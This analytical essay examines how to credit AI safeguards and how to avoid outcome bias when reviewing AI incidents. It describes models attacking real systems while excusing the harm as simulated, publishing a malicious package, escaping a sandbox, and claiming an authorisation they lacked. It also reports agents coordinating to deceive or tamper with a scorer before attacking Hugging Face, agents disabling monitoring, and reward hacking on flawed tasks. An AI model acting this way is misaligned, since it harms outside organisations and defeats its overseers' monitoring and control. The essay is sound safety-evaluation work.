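Credit is easier to divide over many attacks than in a single case. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of attacks and a monitor stops 60%, and they fail independently. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the classifier and 40 of those also get past the monitor, so 4% cause harm. Removing the classifier would raise that rate to 40%, while removing the monitor would raise it to 10%.

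By this measure the classifier accounts for 36 percentage points and the monitor for 6, a total of 42 of the 96. The other 54 points come from attacks that both barriers would have stopped, so neither passes the but-for test for those attacks.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, deals with this overlap. It averages what each barrier adds over every possible order of installation. The classifier cuts the harm rate from 100% to 10% if installed first, or 90 points, and from 40% to 4% if installed after the monitor, or 36 points, for an average of 63. The monitor adds 60 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 33. The two values add up to 96, the full drop from 100% to 4%. With two barriers, the method amounts to splitting the 54 shared points equally.

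| Measure, per 100 attacks | Classifier | Monitor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks it would stop alone | 90 | 60 | How much protection is left if the other barrier breaks down? |
| Extra harm if someone removes it | 36 | 6 | What would we lose by switching it off now? |
| Blocks in the log, with the classifier in front | 90 | 6 | How many attacks did it block in practice? |
| Shapley value | 63 | 33 | How should two teams share the credit? |

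The log is the easiest of these to get, but it is also the easiest to misread, because its counts depend on the order in which the safeguards run. If the developer moved the monitor in front of the classifier, the log would show 60 blocks by the monitor and 36 by the classifier, though the system would be exactly as safe as before.

A developer who wants to drop the monitor to save money should look at the 6-point figure, since the classifier will remain in place. A 6-point increase would still mean two and a half times as much harm. The figure also depends on the classifier remaining as effective as it is now. If attackers improved and the classifier stopped only 50% of attacks, dropping the monitor would raise the harm rate from 20% to 50%.

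The Shapley value would be a poor guide to that decision, because it averages in a case with no classifier. Its equal split of the overlap is also only a convention. But it does avoid the serious mistake of treating redundant safeguards as useless. Suppose a developer runs two identical filters that stop the same 90 attacks in every 100. Removing either one lets no more attacks through, so a developer who tested them separately might decide that both were useless, remove both, and lose all 90 points of protection. The Shapley value credits each filter with 45 points.

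If the classifier in the same example blocked an attack, there is a 60% chance that the monitor would have stopped it anyway, so there is a 40% chance that the classifier made the difference. If the monitor blocked the attack, the classifier had already missed it, so the monitor certainly made the difference. Each catch by the last barrier can therefore matter more than each catch by an earlier one, even if the last barrier catches far fewer attacks. These figures would change if the barriers tended to fail together, as real ones often do.

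### What each safeguard was doing at the time

A safeguard can only get credit for an event it took part in. If it didn't visibly block anything, there are four possibilities, and the incidents of summer 2026 include all of them.

| Status | Example | What the event reveals |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | Safety training did not keep Mythos 5 from publishing a malicious package | The training was too weak for those conditions |
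| Nothing challenged it | No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox | Almost nothing about the sandbox |
| Someone had switched it off | AISI ran its exercise without the developers' cyber classifiers | Nothing about the classifiers, but something about the choice to do without them |
| An outside defence did the work | PyPI's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package | Something about PyPI, and little about the developer's safeguards |

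No model broke out of the sandbox in Anthropic's incidents, because the internet connection was open by mistake. The incidents are evidence that nobody checked the configuration properly, but they are weak evidence of how well a sealed sandbox would hold. In OpenAI's July incident, the sandbox itself failed, since the models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings would have helped Anthropic but probably not OpenAI.

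Outside defences are particularly easy to mistake for a developer's own success. PyPI removed the package only after 15 machines had installed it. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations that its models had broken into by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Another outsider might well have failed to notice too.

A safeguard that is switched off may look like one that nothing has challenged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so there were no alerts. There would also have been no alerts if the classifiers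 had been on and nobody had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had written there. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62, plus a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The classifiers deserve no credit for that result, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary, because contractors doing paid work are probably much less likely to want a biological weapon than the people the classifiers are for. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely, which is a sensible lesson even though this gap did no known harm.

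Developers can make these distinctions easier to draw by stating separately what they expect of each safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes one claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another that other measures would probably keep such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The attacks in Anthropic's tests are evidence against the first claim, which is about the models' behaviour, but they are hardly evidence about monitoring, because it was not running.

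### Testing safeguards on past incidents

If a safeguard was off during an incident, its developer can run it on the transcript afterwards to see whether it would have reacted. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". In September it published detailed tests on three of the four incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
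|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto-mode classifier: share of actions denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop users from attacking others with Claude, and they end a session as soon as they flag a single turn. Anthropic tested three versions, and all of them flagged the instructions before the model had done anything, probably because they described an exercise in breaking into computers. When the researchers scored only the model's actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

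The classifiers would have prevented the incidents, but largely because they would have blocked the exercises themselves. In July Anthropic had found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006. Classifiers strict enough to stop those six would probably have stopped a large share of the harmless runs too, which is why Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests. The result is good evidence that an ordinary user would struggle to carry out such an attack with a released model, but much weaker evidence that the company had a practical way to run these tests safely.

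Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that uses a classifier to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the classifier denies an action, the agent learns why and may try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide. Anthropic believes auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents. The company thinks the classifier did badly on the internal research model because that attack looked unusually like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

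The share of actions denied differs from the chance of preventing harm, because denying one essential step can end an attack and denying many harmless ones may achieve nothing. If denials came at random, even a 7% denial rate would leave only about a 23% chance of getting through 20 actions without one. In a few replays, the internal research model rarely resumed its attack after a denial, so an early denial might have been enough to stop it. But denials probably come in clusters, and a denial after the break-in would come too late to prevent it.

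The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, so even a perfect one would not have prevented the first attack, though it would have limited further damage. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because that model's claims about a simulation misled it. It did flag the internal research model, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed that incident too if the model had not recognised the harm and written about it. The model rarely stopped at that point in replays, so the monitor's success may have depended on the same luck that made the model stop.

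### The trouble with "it would have caught this"

Anthropic published the misses along with the successes, which makes its tests more credible. Even so, a successful test on a past incident overstates a safeguard's effectiveness in several ways.

People choose an incident after it has happened, and they can test many safeguards against it. If a company has five monitors, each with an independent 30% chance of catching an attack, the chance that at least one catches it is 83%. If the company announces only that success, its monitoring will look far better than any single monitor is.

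Sometimes the developer also designed the safeguard with the incident in mind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, built in response to the July incidents, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and any unexpected use of the internet. The company's September analysis found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in those incidents. This check is necessary, but it gives only limited evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, which may look quite different.

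A test on three attacks also doesn't measure false alarms in ordinary use. A monitor that blocked everything would pass it. Suppose a monitor stops nine out of ten dangerous sessions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. If ten in every million sessions are dangerous, it will stop nine of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. Users who lose work this way may demand that the developer loosen the monitor or turn it off.

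A transcript records what the model did when nothing stopped it. If an action had been blocked, everything after it might have gone differently, so the 66% for Mythos 5 includes actions that the model might never have reached. Replaying the run from the first block helps show what the model would have done next. In Anthropic's limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 in most cases, but says it did too little testing to know how often the model would get around a block.

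These problems mostly make a safeguard look better than it is, so a miss on a past incident is more informative than a catch. The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident even though its developer had good reason to want a catch. Anthropic responded by running an additional monitor for such incidents on its internal use.

### Tests planned in advance

Prospective evidence comes from tests set up before anyone knows the result. In a red-team trial, people try to defeat a safeguard and can change tactics when it blocks them, whereas a transcript is fixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a trial lasting weeks in which a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors. That is more worrying than anything in a successful test on an old transcript, even if current models would struggle to do the same. But the trial took place before Anthropic introduced its new blocking monitors,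 so it isn't evidence of how well they work.

Red-team trials can also test a safeguard that no incident has challenged. Before outside evaluators test an unreleased Anthropic model with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to have the model look for flaws in its sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. If it fails after a long and serious effort, the evaluators have a reason to trust the sandbox to contain that model.

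Planted test cases are useful for testing monitors that look for rare misconduct in a large volume of ordinary work. Testers mix invented examples into the work without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Since the testers know how many they planted, they can count the misses, which nobody can do with real misconduct. If a monitor catches 180 of 200 planted cases, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Testers can use the same trial to measure how often the monitor flags innocent work. Planted cases may be cruder than real misconduct, so testers need to keep adding new kinds.

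The most direct evidence comes from comparing results with and without the safeguard. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test a model's dangerous abilities both before and after adding safeguards, and illustrates this with four older models. On questions about hazardous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with fewer than 15%.

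o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked similarly safe when judged only by how often they complied with harmful requests. But o1 knew much more, so its refusals probably prevented more harm, and bypassing them would be more dangerous. Bowen and colleagues couldn't test the models without their safeguards, so they instead used questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. A company could directly compare its own models with and without safeguards.

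Researchers can compare training methods in a similar way, though it is hard to change only one thing. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with some early alignment tasks and another without them. One kind of task gave the model work that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it only for accepting that. The version without these tasks was also trained with a new penalty for needless questions, so either change could have caused a difference between the two. Anthropic's staff found the version without the tasks more usable, and the company released it, but it now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

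Anthropic later ran a cleaner comparison, starting from a point midway through training when the model averaged about 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5 improved to about 4.1, while a version trained from the same point with more alignment tasks reached about 2.8. The extra tasks therefore seem to account for a little over half of the better version's improvement, and the rest of its training for the remainder.

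A comparison can also exaggerate a safeguard's value if the version without it is unrealistically bad. Anthropic screens its training tasks for flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and suspects that this has prevented worse incidents. To see what a model would do without screening, researchers trained one on 80 tasks they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the original model and several released ones did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause serious misconduct. But a normal training run without screening would mix flawed tasks with many sound ones, so the effects would probably be milder.

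To divide credit among several barriers, testers would ideally run the same attacks with every combination of barriers switched on and off. That takes four combinations for two barriers and 32 for five. Testers could instead run one set of attacks and record whether each barrier would block each attack, even after another barrier has blocked it. This would show how much the classifier and the monitor overlap. It would not show what an attacker would try after being blocked, so testers would still need some live runs with one barrier switched off.

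## How outcomes distort safety assessments after release

Laboratory studies of outcome bias compare how people rate the same decision when it has two different outcomes. A real AI incident has only one outcome, so it cannot show how the same reviewers would have judged the same safeguard if things had gone better or worse. It can show whether reviewers had any support for their verdict besides the outcome, and whether the verdict changed while the outcome stayed the same.

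Outcomes can distort an assessment in at least four ways. People may neglect safeguards after a quiet period, overreact to a visible failure, study only the events that did harm, or assume that an event was not severe because it had little impact. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on all four.

### Four ways for a result to mislead

AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access while its tests were uneventful, and Anthropic had a similar gap in its security work. In April 2026 the company began a security campaign and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic wrote in its August account that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' environments. There it had relied largely on one safeguard, the environment's configuration, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

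Anthropic did not yet know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's machine in January. We can only guess whether the apparently clean record influenced where the company sent its engineers, but it gave them no reason to look at evaluations first. Both organisations left a gap open, which is a less serious fault than removing a safeguard that works.

Overreaction is harder to show, because a strict response is excessive only if its drawbacks outweigh the risk it removes. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Anthropic concedes that some of its new measures go further than the incidents might require. For instance, it moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes, although no model had broken out of a sandbox in those incidents. But OpenAI had just disclosed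 that its own models had escaped a sealed sandbox, which gave any developer a good reason to check its sandboxes.

OpenAI's response to its own July incident is more debatable. The company deactivated and encrypted the internal model that was mainly responsible and closed it to research. This contained a dangerous system, but it also prevented anyone from replaying the attack with that model to find out why it behaved as it did.

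People who wait for harm before studying a behaviour miss earlier chances to learn about it. Anthropic's system cards had described biased reasoning before the summer's attacks. In a business simulation, Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, though it had earlier called the practice unethical. Yet the company did not track biased reasoning closely or measure it across training runs until it investigated the attacks.

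Anthropic then scored its models on 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, using a ten-point scale where 1 is best. Mythos 5, the model behind the incident that worried Anthropic most, averaged about 4, while most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Biased reasoning was thus at least as bad in models that had attracted less attention, but someone who studied only the worst attack could easily conclude that it was unique to Mythos 5. Something else, perhaps greater persistence or skill, probably helps explain why Mythos 5 went further.

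Anthropic also searched its training records and found nothing close to the severity of the Mythos 5 incident, but it defined severity by what the model's reasoning led to. Many training tasks use mock websites, where nobody can get hurt. In about one training episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by reasoning that the setting was simulated. It guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other people's accounts and used a colleague's payment card without clear permission.

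These actions did no damage, and the model was right that the setting was simulated. But it later used the same excuse while attacking real systems, so the lack of damage in training was a poor measure of the problem. Anthropic calls the excuse concerning even when the setting is simulated.

### Anthropic's changing verdict on its own incidents

Anthropic published three assessments of the incidents within about six weeks, and they became harsher on its models.

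| Date in 2026 | Verdict | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Closer to operational failures. Claude seemed to attack real targets because it thought they were simulated. | What Claude wrote in its reasoning |
| 31 August | A failure of operational security, plus two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and recklessness | A preliminary investigation |
| September | Serious incidents in which the models' conduct was misaligned, though not in a new way | Closer reading, follow-up questions, replays and tools for examining a model's internal activity |

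The harm cannot explain the change, because Anthropic learned little more about it. The company found a fourth incident in August but considered it less worrying than the other three. On 10 September it corrected two details, and both corrections made the reported harm slightly smaller. The internal research model had got into one neighbouring system rather than several, and PyPI had removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes.

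New evidence explains much of the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because, unlike the copies, it had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt what it saw.

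Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions are harder to excuse. Researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though it had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

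Opus 4.7's answers about permission were similarly unstable. In 75% of them, it said it was authorised to attack the real company, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

Anthropic also now accepts that a model's own account of its beliefs is not enough to support a confident claim about them. That standard would have weakened the July verdict even without new experiments. Some of the contrary evidence was already in the transcripts. Opus 4.7 had called its target a real website, and Mythos 5 had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then reasoned itself out of that concern. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose the incidents, which justifies a preliminary verdict but not a confident one.

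Anthropic was also judging somewhat different things in July and September. In July it emphasised why the models had been able to reach real systems, and in September it examined how they behaved once they got there, because it holds that Claude should act properly even when other safeguards fail. It still considers the configuration error the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment. September's verdict is therefore not a full retraction of July's, which was correct about the network.

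The results did influence one part of the September assessment. Anthropic writes that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures can be. That is a legitimate lesson if the company had underestimated those consequences, however much damage followed this time.

One of its ratings is more open to question. Anthropic's colour-coded summary gave the internal research model the best colour for showing some concern about real-world effects. The model had stopped its own attack, but it rarely did so in replays. Replays in which researchers gave the model a clear way to quit support the rating somewhat better. It always quit within four turns of losing its target, but it quit in only 40% of replays within ten turns of debating whether the internet was real.

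### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released

In September, Anthropic also criticised its decision to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without the early alignment tasks instead of the one trained with them.

| Question | What Anthropic knew then | What it learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks make the model safer? | It had minimal evidence. The version without them scored slightly worse, but within the usual variation between training runs. | More tasks of this kind substantially reduced biased reasoning. |
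| Do they make it less useful? | Weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. | The tasks were probably not particularly to blame for laziness. |
| How well does the released version behave? | It scored about as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. | It was unusually misaligned compared with more recent models. |

There was a reasonable case for the release, given what Anthropic knew then. The tasks were untested, the people who designed them doubted their quality, and the model seemed no worse than one the company already had. Developers also cannot keep every experimental safeguard until someone proves it useless.

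But the case had weaknesses that could be seen without hindsight. A decline within normal variation is weak evidence that nothing has got worse. Suppose scores from identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and leaving out a safeguard lowers them by 4 points on average. Comparing one run with the safeguard to one without it would show a statistically significant difference only about 16% of the time, so a developer who treated a non-significant result as reassuring would usually miss the damage.

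The choice of tests was another weakness. The alignment tasks taught the model to give up when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, but Anthropic had never tested it on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The scores were therefore weak evidence about one of the situations where the tasks were most likely to matter. Staff may also have preferred the released version because its training penalised needless questions, not because it lacked the alignment tasks. A third version with both the alignment tasks and the penalty could have helped show which difference explained their preference, but it would have required more training.

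The decision was defensible but thinly supported given what was known at the time, and wrong given what Anthropic learned later. Anthropic called it a mistake "stemming from imperfect information", which is consistent with both judgments. The later judgment rests on a follow-up experiment as well as the attacks. In that experiment, extra alignment tasks improved the model, and this result would have been equally good evidence about the safeguard even if Mythos 5 had never harmed anyone.

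The account of what Anthropic knew is a recollection from after the incidents. Words such as "small" and "weak" may reflect the records of the time, or they may make an awkward decision look more reasonable. Hindsight could also make the decision look worse, if staff now remember doubts that seemed minor then. Without the attacks, outsiders would probably never have heard about the choice, and the version that staff preferred would have looked like a success.

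### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with access on terms OpenAI had agreed to. On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a service for installing software packages, and some found they could leave messages for one another there.

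About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that would count as proof of success, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. Their attempts to deceive or tamper with the scorer led to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from the later evidence that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

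As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted their codes and passed. The safeguards would have been no better in that case, because the same agents would still have cheated in the same leaky environment. But Hugging Face would have noticed nothing, and OpenAI might have recorded high test scores.

The investigation has its own selection problem because Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the message board. About 58% of those agents joined the attack, but that figure does not apply to all the agents in the experiment. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the attackers would be 3.5% of the total. The other agents may have behaved better, or may never have found the board. An assessment of the safeguards would also need to include earlier incidents from training and a later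 compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, both of which the investigation left out.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. The phrase suggests a disaster that almost happened, and people in the near-miss experiments were more careful when they saw an event that way. It also makes the event sound harmless, but the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so OpenAI can take no credit for stopping it.

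### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

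These are allegations, and hindsight distorts judgments about what was "foreseeable". The mock jurors in the drawbridge study were much more willing to demand a precaution once they knew about the flood. One of the METR report's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, evidently found some of the incident surprising.

How predictable the event was depends on how precisely it is described. Few people could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a package service and attack that particular company. It was much easier to predict that some agents, trained to persist and told to hack, would try to leave a weakly sealed environment. OpenAI had reason to seal the environment and watch it even without foreseeing the details, so an expert's surprise is a limited defence.

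The dates of the alleged warnings matter more than their number. If OpenAI knew of dozens of escapes before 8 July, there is a strong case that an attack was foreseeable, and that case would be just as strong if Hugging Face had never been attacked. If the company found most of the escapes afterwards, by searching old records, they show that its monitoring was poor but not that it ignored a known danger. A fair count would also include the number of tests that ran without an escape.

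Some of California's other evidence comes from after the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and OpenAI's later research on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Although this evidence can't show what OpenAI should have expected in July, it is relevant to whether the company is still a danger. That matters because California wants a court to order changes in the company's practices, as well as penalties and repayment of profits.

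OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint, since a prosecutor who acts only against the developer with the most visible accident could miss others that were equally careless. But it is a weak answer on foreseeability, because the more widely labs recognised the problem, the harder it is to argue that nobody could have expected it.

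### Criticism when little harm followed

Critics sometimes object to an AI incident before it causes serious harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". A group of US state attorneys general objected to OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face attack partly because, according to the Iowa Attorney General, they see an imminent risk of substantial harm to their own states.

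In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. They were criticizing the company's monitoring and disclosure, which were just as slow regardless of what happened to the tip.

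These reactions suggest that people do not always excuse a failure that ends well. The critics may still have been influenced by outcome bias, because the prime minister might have been even harsher if patients had suffered, as might the police if detectives had followed a false lead. Officials also have their own reasons to sound stern about a foreign company's agent or a late notification. The public heard about these cases because somebody found and disclosed them, so the cases cannot show how people treat the harmless failures they come across in ordinary work.

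Anthropic's response to its own minor incidents is stronger counterevidence, because the company gave something up. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and the same behavior could do far more damage on another website.

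The suspension could still be an overreaction, since tests without the internet may not show how a model behaves when it has access. It also came after a summer of much more serious incidents, including Anthropic's own. The company might have let the same minor events pass a year earlier.

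## Review procedures that reduce outcome bias

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does very little. In the drawbridge study, warning the mock jurors about hindsight barely changed their verdicts, and some of Baron and Hershey's students favoured decisions with lucky outcomes while believing they had ignored the outcomes. Procedures are more likely to work if they control what reviewers know, or make reviewers commit to a rating before they learn the outcome.

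### Hiding the outcome

The most direct procedure is to give reviewers an account that stops just before the result. For the AISI incident of July 2026, the account would end when the agent submitted its malicious code, before the maintainer replied. Reviewers would rate AISI's precautions and sign their ratings before reading the rest.

The anaesthetists in Caplan's study judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent, which hiding the outcome from them would have prevented. Forensic science offers some evidence that experts need this protection. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in earlier casework, and said the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample was tiny and the misleading detail was not an outcome, but it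 still influenced experienced examiners.

Reviewers can often guess the outcome of a case even when they aren't told it. If an organisation reviews only incidents, reviewers know that something went wrong in each case. Mixing ten incidents with 30 uneventful runs would hide which cases went wrong, but reviewers would have four times as much to read. They will still recognise a famous case such as the attack on Hugging Face. Whoever writes the account also knows the outcome and may pick the facts that lead up to it. A raw transcript cut at a fixed point avoids that problem but takes much longer to read.

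Reviewers should see the outcome only after their first rating, because it can be evidence of facts they didn't know. They should then be free to change the rating, as long as they write down what they learned from the outcome.

### Writing things down before release

People misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate how likely various outcomes of the trips were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher figures than they really had for events they believed had happened.

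A dated record made before release protects against outcome bias. It should give the failure rate the team expects and why, the attacks the team tested, the alternatives the team rejected, and the results that would lead the team to replace the safeguard. Reviewers can then see what the team knew without relying on its members' memories. For Anthropic's release of Mythos 5, a note written at the time would be better evidence than the company's later account.

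Writing down reasons can help even after reviewers know the outcome. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues found that neuropsychologists who already knew a patient's diagnosis showed less hindsight bias if they first wrote a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct.

Reviewers usually need many results to grade a company's forecasts. If a company gives each of 40 safeguards a 5% chance of failing within a year, about two should fail. If eight fail, the company's estimates were probably too low, or the failures had a common cause.

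Written forecasts take hours to prepare, but legal risk may deter companies more. A prosecutor could use a dated 5% estimate to argue that the company foresaw an escape, so its lawyers may prefer vague wording. Teams can also overstate the risk of failure so that no failure looks surprising. A reviewer can discourage this by using the same estimate to judge whether the release was reasonable, because a team that predicts a 30% failure rate then has to explain why it went ahead.

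### Comparing matched cases

Reviewers can also rate two versions of a case side by side, one with a good ending and one with a bad ending. For the AISI incident, the second version would have the maintainer accept the code. A reviewer who rates AISI's precautions differently in the two versions has to justify the gap when only the maintainer's reply differs.

Comparing a lucky and an unlucky agent directly led most people in Kneer and Machery's study to blame them equally, but not to punish them equally. Baron and Hershey's students, who rated the lucky and unlucky versions of each case at widely separated points, were less consistent. Seeing the versions together may explain the difference, but the two studies also asked different questions.

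Equal ratings are consistent but not necessarily correct. A reviewer who has just read about a disaster may judge both versions too harshly. Reviewers can also see what the exercise is for and give equal ratings to look fair.

Real pairs are harder to find but more useful. Suppose two companies use the same filter and an attacker gets past it at only one of them. Reviewing both would show the lucky company that it has the same weakness.

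### Holding people to account for process

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a judgment makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under certain conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain their decision, and they should not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and judge the decision process rather than the outcome. Otherwise people tend to say what the audience likes or defend what they have already done. Few of these conditions hold when a safety team is called in after an accident to face angry executives.

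Later research with Tetlock complicates the advice. In a ten-month forecasting tournament reported in 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the second group shared knowledge that was more useful to others.

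The forecasters could learn from frequent results, which a team guarding against a rare disaster doesn't have. A company could therefore hold its monitoring staff accountable for how many planted test cases they catch, and judge decisions about catastrophic risks by the reasoning behind them. Reviewing the reasoning takes more expertise and can reward good paperwork over good judgment.

### Recognising near misses

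All of these procedures need a case to review, and people often fail to notice near misses. Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers studied this in a paper published online in 2013, using a database of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA’s Tragedies* (atesmeh, 2014), an article in Design World, reports that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, instead of treating them as successes, when its leaders stressed the importance of both the project and safety. Madsen said that people "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened", but that effective leadership can change this.

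The researchers did not assign leaders' messages at random, so something else may explain part of the pattern. For example, leaders may stress safety after an accident, when engineers are already more alert. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments in which people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. Leaders can easily send such messages, but Madsen warned that talk is not enough because employees notice what managers really value.

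Employees also have to feel safe reporting what they notice. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others submit confidential reports, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

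The system has collected more than a million reports, many about events that left no damage for an inspector to find. Its effect on flight safety is harder to show, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports can't be used to measure danger either, since reporting is voluntary.

Critics object that no-blame systems weaken accountability. Aviation partly addresses this by keeping investigations separate from punishment, so courts and regulators can still act against a reckless pilot. The objection is stronger for AI companies because a company that saves money on careless testing may leave most of the harm to outsiders, whereas a pilot shares the danger with the passengers. One compromise is to protect employees who report a problem while leaving the company liable. The company would still have its own reasons to stay silent, as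 California's use of OpenAI's published disclosures in its lawsuit illustrates.

### Giving investigators the missing facts

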